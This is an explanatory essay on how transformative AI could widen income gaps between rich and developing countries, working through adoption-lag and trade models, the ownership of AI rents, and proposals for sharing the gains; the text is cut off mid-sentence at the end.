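In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high. The early figure is rough because nobody has a direct estimate for Mali in 1800. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the wider divergence between countries since 1820 to differences in how they adopted technology. Late adoption can't explain the whole gap between Britain and Mali, though, since Mali spent decades under French colonial rule.

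British incomes grew on average only 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Malian ones, but over about 225 years that widened the gap fivefold. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, a ten-year delay opens a gap of about the same size in 25 years.

### Machines that produce more machines

The technical note behind the post, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks and filing taxes. Either people or machines can do each one. Output is

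Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1−f)

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do 40% of the tasks, firms spread them over that 40% and spread their workers over the other 60%. Every task is necessary, so doing one of them very well cannot make up for skipping another.

If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by a factor of 2^f, where f is the share of tasks that machines do. Output grows by 32% when machines do 40% of tasks, 87% when they do 90%, and 100% when they do everything. A country can add machines faster than workers, so its growth speeds up as f rises.

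Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Latham-Proença assumes that machine costs fall at a steady rate and that most tasks are moderately difficult. Automation therefore follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and slowing again when only the hardest tasks are left.

Growth at the frontier starts at 2% a year and reaches 18% when machines do everything. To estimate growth between those points, Latham-Proença adds 5 percentage points to the growth rate to allow for machines wearing out. He then assumes that this total rises by about 13% each time machines take over another tenth of the tasks that people did at the start. When machines have taken over half of those tasks, growth is 7.7% a year. He calls this method a shortcut, since a full calculation would need many more assumptions.

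The 18% comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which simulates an economy after full automation. In the simulation, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out annually. People discount the future by 4% a year, and a parameter of 2 represents their being somewhat reluctant to consume less now to consume more later. Long-run growth is then (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% a year.

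People in that economy invest 56% of what they produce. If they invested 25%, growth would be only 2.5% a year (0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10), even with the same machines. Shortages of land, minerals or energy could also slow growth. Latham-Proença presents the 18% as a published benchmark, not as his own forecast.

### Why poorer countries automate later

In the model, a poorer country follows the same S-shaped curve a fixed number of years later. Latham-Proença calculates this lag as

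D = h × log₂(R)

where *h* is the time machine costs take to halve. *R* is the country's cost disadvantage, meaning how many times higher the cost of machines is there, relative to the cost of labour, than at the frontier. If costs halve every three years and the disadvantage is tenfold, the lag is about ten years (3 × 3.32).

The same formula gives the wait of just over four years for Tarvian accountancy firms in the earlier example, where the price of AI halved every year and wages differed 20-fold (1 × log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3). If the price halved every three years, they would wait 13 years. But comparing wages alone exaggerates the disadvantage. Latham-Proença notes that an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle but also process fewer accounts, so the difference in cost per account is much smaller.

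The Coefficient Giving post applies the same reasoning to a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker in Lilongwe who costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, the robot would become worth buying there after about 14 years.

Anything that makes machines more expensive or less useful, such as tariffs, power cuts or costly loans, also lengthens the lag in adoption. The Center for Global Development warns that if firms in poor countries can't borrow to invest, AI may bring growth to only a few rich countries. Latham-Proença expects borrowing to become harder during the transition because investors will move money to wherever growth is fastest.

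The formula leaves out one cause of delay. Poorer countries earn more of their income from farming, mining and other physical work, which AI will probably automate later than office work.

A model from International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any lag. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the poorer country starts out less productive. Better robots still widen the gap, because the richer country has higher wages and so more reason to use them.

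Latham-Proença chose a ten-year lag for the central scenario. He started with the gap of six to eight years between fast and slow adopters of recent technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data, then added a few years because poorer countries use new technologies less intensively. He also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

### What a ten-year delay costs

Latham-Proença compares two paths for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which he counts as part of the frontier. Both paths start from an average income of $4,200 and include ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. The extra growth from AI begins immediately on one path and ten years later on the other. The frontier takes 15 years to automate fully, so the delayed path reaches full speed in year 25.

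The technical note's equations give these incomes:

| Years since the transition began | Average income with no delay | Average income with a ten-year delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1.0 |
| 10 | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.4 |
| 15 | $16,900 | $6,400 | 2.7 |
| 20 | $42,700 | $9,700 | 4.4 |
| 25 | $108,000 | $21,800 | 5.0 |

After 25 years, the 10-year delay leaves average income at about a fifth of what it would have been. Income without the delay would be e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95 times as high, where 0.16 is the 16 percentage points AI adds to annual growth and 10 is the delay in years.

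People in the delayed countries still become much richer. Their average income rises to about five times its starting level, nearly three times the $7,800 that ordinary growth alone would have produced. But most of the gain comes late. In year 15, when automation at the frontier is complete, AI has added less than $300 to their average income.

The one-fifth figure compares developing countries with what they could have been, not with rich countries. The gap between them and the frontier would widen about 4.4-fold rather than fivefold, because their ordinary growth is half a percentage point faster than the frontier's.

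The lost income has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 years of current world output. Shortening the lag from ten years to nine would be worth about $43 trillion.

Coefficient Giving also converts the loss into lives, valuing one life saved as highly as raising 6,600 people's incomes by 1% for a year. By that standard, the ten-year delay is as bad as losing 1.86 billion lives, and shortening it by one year is as good as saving 115 million. A charity can use these figures to compare ways to spend money, but they are not forecasts of deaths.

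### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The welfare costs are Latham-Proença's, rescaled so that the central case is 100, and the ratios follow from his formula.

| Change to the central case | Income ratio once the gap stops widening | Welfare cost over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100 |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 | 60 |
| Lag of 20 years | 24.5 | 123 |
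| Machines take over half of human tasks | 1.8 | 37 |
| Machines take over three-quarters of human tasks | 2.7 | 64 |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 2.2 | 52 |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 16.4 | 170 |
| Transition takes 30 years | 5.0 | 40 |
| Transition takes 5 years | 5.0 | 147 |

The final gap depends on the lag multiplied by the extra growth, so moderate reductions in both can shrink it greatly. With a five-year lag and half of human tasks automated, the ratio is only 1.3. The gap from a 20-year lag looks surprisingly small in the last column because it is still widening when the 25 years end.

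### Speed and date

The ratios in these calculations do not depend on the calendar date of human-level AI. Year zero is when automation begins to speed up at the frontier, whether that happens in 2028 or 2048. Latham-Proença's follow-up, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026), also assumes such a transition without predicting when it will come.

The speed of the transition matters much more, though a faster one is not always worse for poorer countries. If machine costs fall faster, both the transition and the lag get shorter. If costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, the transition takes 7.5 years and the lag falls to five years, so the gap opens sooner but stops widening at 2.2 to one.

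This helps only if cost is holding a country back. If Tarvia lacks electricity, or manufacturers sell their first robots to firms in high-wage countries, cheaper machines may not shorten its lag much. Tarvia would then stay ten years behind while the frontier sped up.

A later date could still help by giving countries time to prepare. If Tarvia used the extra years to cut its cost disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, its lag would fall from ten years to seven and the final ratio from 5 to about 3.

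### Would AI speed up growth this much?

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, as the Coefficient Giving post acknowledges. If it added half a point a year, a ten-year delay would leave incomes about 5% lower. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 5% in 2050. If growth peaked at that rate, the ratio of incomes without the delay to incomes with it would be about 1.35.

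Latham-Proença replies that people who expected powerful AI have a better record over the past five years than those who doubted it. Their record is better on what AI can do, but most forecasters were also right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP. His better reply is that the scenario only describes what happens if AI does transform the leading economies. In that case, 18% might even be too low, since some economists find that growth could keep accelerating without limit once machines can do research and build other machines.

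Physical work could also be hard to automate. Latham-Proença assumes that robots will be able to do nearly all of it, from cooking to construction, and concedes that his main point becomes "much less important" if they can't. In that case, poorer countries, which have many young workers, could specialise in making physical goods for export. This concession matters because the forecasts of human-level AI in 2027 or 2050 are mostly about cognitive work. AI could reach human level as those forecasts define it while there is still plenty of demand for the work of Tarvian builders and shoemakers.

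If robots become good enough, exports will be a less promising source of growth. Latham-Proença sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would do better against automated factories than it does now. He expects more demand for minerals, energy and tourism, but thinks these opportunities will be narrow. Exports of office services may do no better. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026) calls growth based on call centres and back-office work "dead". He also praises Latham-Proença's account of how developing countries could grow by acquiring machines with AI built in, though he says his own opinions on the subject are worth very little.

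### Could the lag be shorter, or never end?

AI might shorten the lag by supplying missing know-how, for instance to a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers. Björkegren adds that businesses could move more easily, since they would no longer have to locate where skilled people gather. Latham-Proença thinks this is a reason for hope but doubts it can outweigh low wages, expensive finance and poor infrastructure.

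The World Bank's claim that AI could fit a century of development into a decade is more optimistic than his model, but by less than it sounds. At full speed, incomes in the model grow about as much in ten years as they would in 74 years of ordinary growth, though the delayed countries wait a long time for that decade to begin.

Regulation in rich countries might narrow the gap too, if it slowed automation there and poorer countries had fewer rules. Latham-Proença doubts that rich countries will regulate heavily enough while they compete with one another. He thinks that if they did, the Gulf states and richer middle-income countries would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

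The lag could also be worse than he assumes. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Electrification is still incomplete in much of the world. Most countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and investing the earnings in machines, and AI may prevent others from doing the same.

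Latham-Proença accepts that his model is probably too optimistic here, because it lets even Mali reach the American level of automation after ten years. If machines in a poorer country took over only three-quarters of human tasks, by his formula AI would add about ten percentage points to that country's growth instead of 16. If that difference lasted, the gap would double about every 12 years.

### After the transition

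Even if all of this is right, the gap might be only a brief problem on the way to a rich world. Latham-Proença considers four ways the scenario could continue after year 25.

| Future | Growth | Income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stays high everywhere | Stays at about five to one |
| Fade | Slows at the frontier first, then elsewhere | Closes |
| Singularity | Keeps speeding up at the frontier | Keeps widening |
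| Convergence | Stays high, and is highest in poorer countries | Closes |

In his equations, everyone on the plateau is far richer than today, but the inequality that opened during the transition is permanent if nothing else changes, because no force closes the gap.

If the boost fades, poorer countries catch up because they are still growing quickly after the frontier has slowed, but their people will still have lived through many poorer years. If AI eventually multiplied everyone's income by ten, people would lose about as much from a ten-year delay, in proportional terms, as from living for ten years on a tenth of the final income. Closing the gap later would not make up for the school or medicine a child missed in those years.

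Latham-Proença finds the singularity too hard to analyse. It might make goods so abundant that differences in income stop mattering. It might also let whoever is ahead set the rules for everyone else permanently, which is close to Davidson's worry about one country outgrowing the rest.

He thinks the gap would be short-lived only under convergence, with poorer countries growing faster than the frontier after the transition. This requires growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free. In his model, it comes mainly from machines, which someone owns and has to build, sell and ship. But a country could also copy the machines, as in Davidson's example of a German factory that learns to build its own robots, and would then need to import fewer of them.

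Even if developing countries later grew much faster than the frontier, they would need decades to close the income gap left by the delay. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person grew by about 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States. If developing countries outgrew the frontier by the same 3.4 percentage points after year 25, closing a fivefold gap would take about 47 years.

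## Who earns the income from AI

Even if Tarvia adopted every AI system on the day it went on sale, much of the gain could go to other countries. In the earlier example, AI added $20 billion to Tarvian firms' sales, and $11 billion of that went to foreign suppliers and shareholders. Economic models give different results for such a country, mainly because they use different assumptions about which workers AI replaces and who owns the AI.

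### Why wages could converge while incomes diverge

A simple trade model published in 2026 covers workers and owners separately. It adapts the Heckscher–Ohlin model, in which a country exports goods that make heavy use of whatever it has in abundance. For example, Taiwan has many engineers and exports chips, while Bangladesh has many workers with little schooling and exports clothes.

The model divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South, each with skilled and unskilled workers. "Skilled" only means that a job requires formal education. Because goods sell at the same price everywhere, trade leads each kind of worker to earn the same wage in both regions. The North is richer only because more of its people are skilled.

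AI then replaces skilled workers but not unskilled ones, on the assumption that it will do office work before physical work. The owners of the AI receive what skilled people would have earned for the same work, and these earnings are the AI rents.

The table below illustrates the mechanism with round numbers. The world has 100 people. Twenty live in the North, where half are skilled, and 80 live in the South, where a quarter are. Output is

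Y = c × S^0.63 × U^0.37

where *S* is all the skilled work done by people or AI, *U* is unskilled work and *c* is a constant. Skilled work always earns 63% of the world's income under this formula. As in the published model, the North owns 80% of the AI.

| | No AI | AI does half of skilled work | AI does three-quarters of skilled work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled wage | $20,000 | $15,500 | $12,000 |
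| Unskilled wage | $5,000 | $7,750 | $12,000 |
| Average wage, North | $12,500 | $11,600 | $12,000 |
| Average wage, South | $8,750 | $9,700 | $12,000 |
| AI rents per person, North | $0 | $18,600 | $43,200 |
| AI rents per person, South | $0 | $1,150 | $2,700 |
| Average income, North | $12,500 | $30,200 | $55,200 |
| Average income, South | $8,750 | $10,850 | $14,700 |
| North–South income ratio | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

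AI makes skilled work plentiful, so skilled wages fall. Unskilled workers earn more because there is more skilled work to combine with theirs. For example, if AI can design a thousand shirts in a morning, people are still needed to sew them. In the last column, both kinds of worker earn the same, and the gap in average wages between North and South has disappeared. But the ratio of Northern to Southern incomes has risen from 1.4 to 3.8, because each Northerner receives 16 times as much in AI rents as each Southerner.

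The South's average income still rises by about two-thirds. To stop the gap from widening, the South would have to own about two-thirds of the AI, both in this example and in the published model. In the example, this is because AI takes over income that skilled workers used to earn, and two-thirds of the world's skilled workers live in the South. If the South owned 80% of the AI, matching its share of the population, the gap would close completely once wages had converged.

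Actual ownership is far from either figure. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Competition as a substitute for ownership

The rents in the model last only while suppliers can charge much more than AI costs to provide. If suppliers compete until the price barely covers chips, electricity and other costs, users keep the gain. Suppose competition cuts the rents in the last column of the table by 78%, output stays the same, and workers everywhere share the savings equally. Average income would then be about $30,000 in the North and $21,000 in the South, the same as if the South were given two-thirds of the AI.

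But if model developers all need chips from the same few companies, a price war among them could simply move the rents from the developers to Nvidia and TSMC.

The model also exaggerates how much of the gap between countries comes from skills. Schoellman estimates in *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences Revisited* that skills, machines and other inputs account for 55–70% of the differences in output per worker. Older methods gave 30%, and most of the increase comes from better measurement of skills. This supports the model's use of skills as the mechanism, but a good deal of the gap still comes from management, institutions and technology.

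Trade doesn't equalise wages in practice either. The American accountant in the earlier example earned 20 times as much as the Tarvian one. The model is also static, so it can't show a country educating its workers or buying machines with its export earnings.

Its prediction about wages could also be backwards. If AI makes skilled workers more productive without replacing them, their wages rise, and the North has more of them. Björkegren expects AI that assists knowledge workers to favour rich countries for this reason. Whether it assists or replaces them therefore matters a great deal for the question that Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) pose in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*

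### When a foreign monopolist sets the price

In the trade model, the South gets richer even when the North owns most of the AI. But *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how a country that imports AI could be worse off than it would be without AI.

The modeled country has two sectors, both of which sell only to local customers. Firms in one sector can adopt AI from a foreign supplier, and adopters no longer employ any unskilled workers. The displaced workers look for jobs in the other sector, which lowers wages there. The supplier charges adopters a usage fee for each unit they produce and an access fee for having the system, and both fees leave the country.

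The change in the country's welfare is the product of three ratios:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

The first ratio compares unit costs before and after AI (*m*₀ and *m*₁). The share of spending that goes to the sector using AI is α. The second ratio measures the loss of variety when the access fee φ, added to a firm's other fixed costs *F*, drives some firms out of business. The number σ is higher when customers switch more easily between products. The last ratio compares national income after AI with income before it.

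Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 3. Suppose also that AI lowers unit costs by 20% after the usage fee, the access fee is a quarter of other fixed costs, and national income falls by 8%. Welfare is then 1.25^0.5 × 0.8^0.25 × 0.92 ≈ 0.97, so the country is about 3% worse off although its firms have become more efficient. With no access fee and no fall in income, it would be 12% better off.

Firms adopt AI anyway because each considers only its own costs. A Tarvian insurer that replaces its clerks does not count the lower wages of cleaners who now compete with the former clerks for work, or the money that leaves Tarvia. The AI supplier can usually raise its fees until firms are only slightly better off adopting AI than not.

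In this model, firms either automate fully or not at all, so a slightly higher price for AI makes goods more expensive without bringing any jobs back. Unskilled workers can therefore be harmed both when AI arrives and when its price rises. In many other models, a higher price would help displaced workers by discouraging the use of AI.

This result depends on several assumptions. In the simplest case Athey and Scott Morton examine, where the country can sell everything it makes at fixed world prices, cheaper AI always raises national income. The country loses only if the supplier has a lot of market power and displaced workers have few productive jobs to go to. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that open models and fast followers might limit that power. The short capability lags in 2026 are encouraging, because a supplier will struggle to charge monopoly prices for something a free model can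 do four months later.

### When AI replaces unskilled work

The 2026 trade model gives an optimistic forecast for Southern wages because it assumes that AI never automates work such as sewing. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, consider the opposite case, in which machines replace the cheap labour that many developing countries export.

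The economic model uses the formula Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, including the skills of educated workers, and *L* is raw labour. Labour receives the share 1 − α of output. Automation raises α, which increases output when capital is plentiful but reduces labour's share. The table shows the effect of raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 when there are two units of capital per worker.

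| | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2.0 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| Just after automation | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| After capital has adjusted | 3.6 | 1.89 | 0.95 |

World output rises by 7% at once, but wages fall by 11%. A country that exports only labour-intensive goods therefore loses 11% of its export income. For a small rise in α, wages fall whenever capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)), or about 5.3 in this example.

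Automation also makes capital more profitable, so people invest until its return has dropped back to the old level. By then the wage is 20% higher than at the start. The middle row therefore understates the long-run wage, but a textile worker might earn the wage in that row for 20 years.

The recovery may also never happen. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if land or minerals are scarce enough, their owners can receive the gains while workers remain permanently worse off. Unskilled workers can also remain worse off if skilled workers receive the gains. When machines can replace people completely, the cost of a machine caps what anyone can earn for the same job.

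If AI helps factories and vehicles use less fuel, that would help the climate but reduce the income of countries that rely on oil exports to pay for food. Exporters of rare earths might benefit from AI, because chips and robots need these metals.

In the IMF staff model by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, which predicted a widening gap even without an adoption lag, robots also replace unskilled workers. The model also includes investment, which flows to rich countries to pay for the robots, and output in the poorer region falls for a time. The poorer region also receives less for its exports because robots can make similar goods.

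| Model | Workers whom AI replaces | Result for poorer countries | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 trade model | Skilled | Wages catch up but incomes fall behind | Competition that removes most AI rents |
| Athey and Scott Morton | Unskilled, in firms that import AI | Importing country can lose overall | Several competing suppliers, or good jobs elsewhere |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Raw labour | Exporters of cheap labour lose, at least at first | More capital, if natural resources are plentiful |
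| Alonso and colleagues | Unskilled | Investment leaves and export prices fall | Robots that mainly replace skilled workers |

The predictions about wages could come true one after the other. If AI automates desk work in the 2030s and physical work in the 2040s, Southern wages might first catch up with Northern ones and then fall behind again. A Tarvian shoemaker would do well for a decade, and her country could buy its own machines in that time.

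### Where the profits go

The profits from a country's factories can go to owners abroad. Foreign investors own more than 70% of TSMC's shares, for example, so most of its dividends leave Taiwan, though Taiwanese workers, suppliers and the government still earn income from its chips. Foreigners also own close to a fifth of American shares. Norway has no frontier AI laboratory, but its oil fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed companies and so receives a small share of nearly all AI profits.

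The companies earning the most from AI so far have not always been those that build the models. Nvidia, the chipmaker, made about $73 billion in profit in the financial year ending January 2025, while OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. These figures can change quickly, and a laboratory that reached human-level AI well before its rivals might earn a much larger share of the income.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect a few "superstar" firms in a few countries to serve the whole world. Their article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, compares an AI company to a village cobbler. The best cobbler once mended only a few more shoes than the second best, but if she could mend unlimited shoes, everyone would go to her. The comparison fits software better than AI, because every answer from an AI model uses some compute, and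 a supplier short of chips has to leave some customers to its rivals.

Poor countries would struggle to buy a share of these profits. At a 5% annual return, Tarvia would need to own $160 billion of shares in AI companies to earn back the $8 billion its firms spend on AI each year. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments little to spend on AI industries.

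Hosting data centres is a cheaper way to earn income from AI, but it brings a weaker claim on the profits. The host country receives rent and payments for electricity, which are largely fixed. If the AI running there becomes ten times as valuable, the owners of the chips and models get most of the increase.

Proenca thinks poor countries should concentrate on owning productive machines, such as robots, and criticises proposals for state funds that would buy shares in frontier AI companies. A Tarvian warehouse that owns its robots keeps the profit from using them and gains experience. But it takes more risk than a shareholder, since robots earn nothing during a power cut.

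Tadepalli regards money as the main obstacle to this strategy, because poor countries would have to import the machines from rich ones. Money may be flowing out of poor countries instead. If data centres in Texas pay 15% a year and a Tarvian tractor company pays 8%, Tarvian savers will want to invest in Texas. They would then own some of the AI and receive some of its rents. But people with savings to invest abroad are rarely poor, and the tractor company would still lack a loan.

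So far, this "uphill" flow is mostly a prediction. The United States attracts far more private AI investment than any other country, but it was already drawing in large amounts of foreign savings decades before the AI boom.

### Outsourced work

AI could take income from developing countries most directly in call centres and back offices. Many of these countries, especially in Africa, have tried to grow by selling office services abroad instead of building factories. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, such remote work pays two to four times as much as manufacturing and has better working conditions.

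Suppose an American bank pays a Tarvian call centre $10 million a year and then switches to an AI service that costs $3 million. The bank saves $7 million and the AI company gains $3 million in sales. Tarvia loses $10 million in exports, even if Tarvians use AI enthusiastically themselves.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment was shrinking worldwide. The decline started in rich countries, around the time AI chatbots spread.

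The timing suggests that AI contributed but doesn't prove it. Athey and Scott Morton think trade in services such as call-centre outsourcing may shrink considerably. Some countries could still gain work for a while if Western companies cut costs by using AI for easy calls and moving the difficult ones to Manila, though human-level AI could take those too.

Most people in developing countries have never worked in such an office. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs there and more than a third in high-income countries, as Stenlund (2026) reports in *Världsbanken*. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) finds that where AI does affect work in low- and middle-income countries, it mostly replaces labour, while AI that assists workers is concentrated in richer countries. This sounds more worrying, but it is compatible with the World Bank's estimate. AI may threaten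 few jobs in Tarvia, but those few are among the best-paid.

Losing them would also close a route out of poverty for others. Tadepalli thinks this route was overrated even before AI, because other countries could not easily copy how India and the Philippines succeeded. He is also sceptical of expanding services for the home market, such as transport and shops, an alternative the economist Dani Rodrik favours. These services are harder to automate from abroad, but they need goods to carry and sell, so they can't grow far without manufacturing.

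Trade can bring gains as well as losses. A Tarvian hospital benefits if AI makes imported medicines cheaper, even if nobody in Tarvia uses AI. But *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that countries that want to keep selling in the industries AI affects most ultimately have no substitute for strong adoption at home.

### Who gains inside the leading countries

Even if most AI income goes to the United States, most Americans might see little of it. Workers' share of American income was already shrinking before ChatGPT existed, with pay and benefits falling from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to about 53% in 2019.

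Labour's share has fallen further since then, but nobody has shown that AI is the main cause. Korinek and Stiglitz attribute much of the earlier decline to weaker unions, changes in labour law and globalisation, alongside technology. The AI boom may have contributed to the recent fall by raising the profits of chip and cloud companies. Part of the fall could also be an accounting effect, because gross income includes the depreciation of equipment, and AI chips lose their value within a few years.

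If AI were replacing American workers on a large scale, we would expect employment figures to show it. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment. Those studies could still miss an effect on pay. When AI takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment in that job can grow while its wages fall.

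*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates how large the effects could become by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The 60% starting point is higher than the 53% for 2019, probably because it includes part of what self-employed people earn.

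Workers' total pay can rise even if their share of income falls. If labour's share fell from 60% to 45%, total pay would stay the same if the economy grew by a third, which would take about two years at 15% annual growth. Workers as a group could gain from the third year onwards, though those left unemployed would not.

The people who lose their jobs to AI might be fairly well off. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) finds that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing high earners. But high earners also own more shares, so their investment gains could increase wealth inequality even as wage inequality falls. The richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

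In the last column of the trade model's table, the average Northerner has an income of $55,200 a year. If the richest tenth of Northerners own nine-tenths of their region's AI, each of them receives about $400,000 and the other Northerners average $16,800. The $16,800 is only $2,100 more than the average Southerner's income, and $3,200 less than a skilled Northerner earned before AI.

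## Ways to spread the gains, and how long they take

Leading countries and companies could share access to AI, the income from it, ownership of it, or control over its development. Some of this happens through ordinary trade, which *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes from deliberate sharing. Deliberate sharing is still mostly at the proposal stage. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) found no systematic mechanisms for it.

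In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technologies, partly because inventors build on knowledge from around the world. They contrast a London family that kept its obstetric forceps secret for over a century with Volvo, which let other carmakers copy its 1959 seat belt for free. Their argument gives leaders a reason to share, but leaders may not act on it.

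### Access to models and compute

In GovAI's full report on benefit sharing, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) identify three motives for sharing: to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries develop and regulate technology for themselves, and to serve the leading countries' own foreign policy. Cheap access to foreign models can help poorer countries grow but does little to make them technologically independent.

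Access to models is the easiest thing to share, because a company can cut its prices without anyone else's agreement. In January 2025 no leading developer charged less in poorer countries, but OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan in India. Governments can also subsidise access, though they have spent little on it. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI.

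Donors could share compute by setting up a common pool or by paying recipients' cloud bills. The United States, Britain and the European Union already fund compute, but mostly for their own researchers. Compute is also of limited use without engineers, who may leave the country. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

Subsidies for access may prove unnecessary. In January 2025, sending a million tokens to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and receiving a million back cost $18, or about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. If the price of a model that capable fell tenfold in a year, the same use would cost less than 2%. Most of the money in a five-year subsidy might therefore be spent after users had stopped needing it.

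Electricity and internet connections will not get cheaper nearly as fast, so they are a better use of the money. One study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12% in the countryside. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with this infrastructure and with AI tools for specific tasks in health or farming, which are hard to misuse. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that a country's ability to use new knowledge matters more for catching up than its access to AI. If this is right, even free access for everyone would leave most of the income gap in place.

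Wider access also helps people who want to do harm, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Suppliers can reduce this danger by keeping models on their own servers, but then they can also cut users off, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could threaten to withdraw access to get its way on other matters. It could also restrict trade and then present an exemption as a favor.

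### Income from companies' promises

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company makes the promise early, when profits that large are still unlikely, so its shareholders expect to give up little.

Suppose a company promises a fifth of any yearly profit above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion). If its profit reached $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $180 billion. That is most of what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2023, but divided among the 5.4 billion people in developing countries outside China, it comes to $33 each. Nvidia's profit of $73 billion would have to grow 15-fold before the company owed anything under such a promise.

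A windfall clause needs only the agreement of the company and its shareholders, and no government collects the money. The main objection is that they may change their minds when the promise becomes expensive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025, before it had ever made an annual profit, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

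Supporters reply that companies are more likely to keep legally binding promises, but OpenAI's cap was already part of its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh its social mission against shareholders' interests but does not require it to give profits away. The Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share AI's wealth, thinks some redistribution may be necessary but is unlikely to be enough, because redistribution depends on powerful actors continuing to share.

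### Income from taxes

Taxes don't rely on a company's goodwill, but a country's ability to tax a company's profits depends on where the company is. The United States can tax the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Tarvia usually can't, so it needs a tax on what its people buy.

*Position* proposes a token tax, a percentage added to the price of using a model and paid to the government of the country where the user is. Cloud companies would count the tokens and report them. The proposal would exempt businesses' purchases, following the standard economic advice not to tax what firms use in production.

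This exemption would cost Tarvia most of the revenue. If Tarvians spent $500 million a year on AI for personal use, a 10% tax would raise $50 million. The same rate on the $8 billion that Tarvian firms spend would raise another $800 million if they kept buying as much. The exemption also covers most of the AI that replaces workers, and the replacement of workers is the main reason for proposing the tax.

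Who ends up paying the tax depends on competition. A monopolist has to absorb most of it if it already charges as much as Tarvian firms are willing to pay. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, Tarvians pay the tax themselves.

Governments must also be able to count the tokens. *Position* acknowledges that reliable external audits are still an unsolved problem and a firm running an open-weight model on its own machines could escape the tax. A simpler version of the tax partly exists, since many countries charge value-added tax on imported digital services.

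The United States or China might retaliate against a token tax. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. *Position* argues that a coalition would be harder to pressure, and points out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But EU members have to agree unanimously on taxes, and they gave up on a common digital services tax in 2019. France, Italy and Spain then introduced their own, so countries can sometimes pass a tax individually when a coalition can't agree on one.

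Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be before a government could use income from it to fund a large payment to everyone. The benchmark is 11% of GDP, enough to give each American adult $12,000 a year. In the model, the required productivity is proportional to

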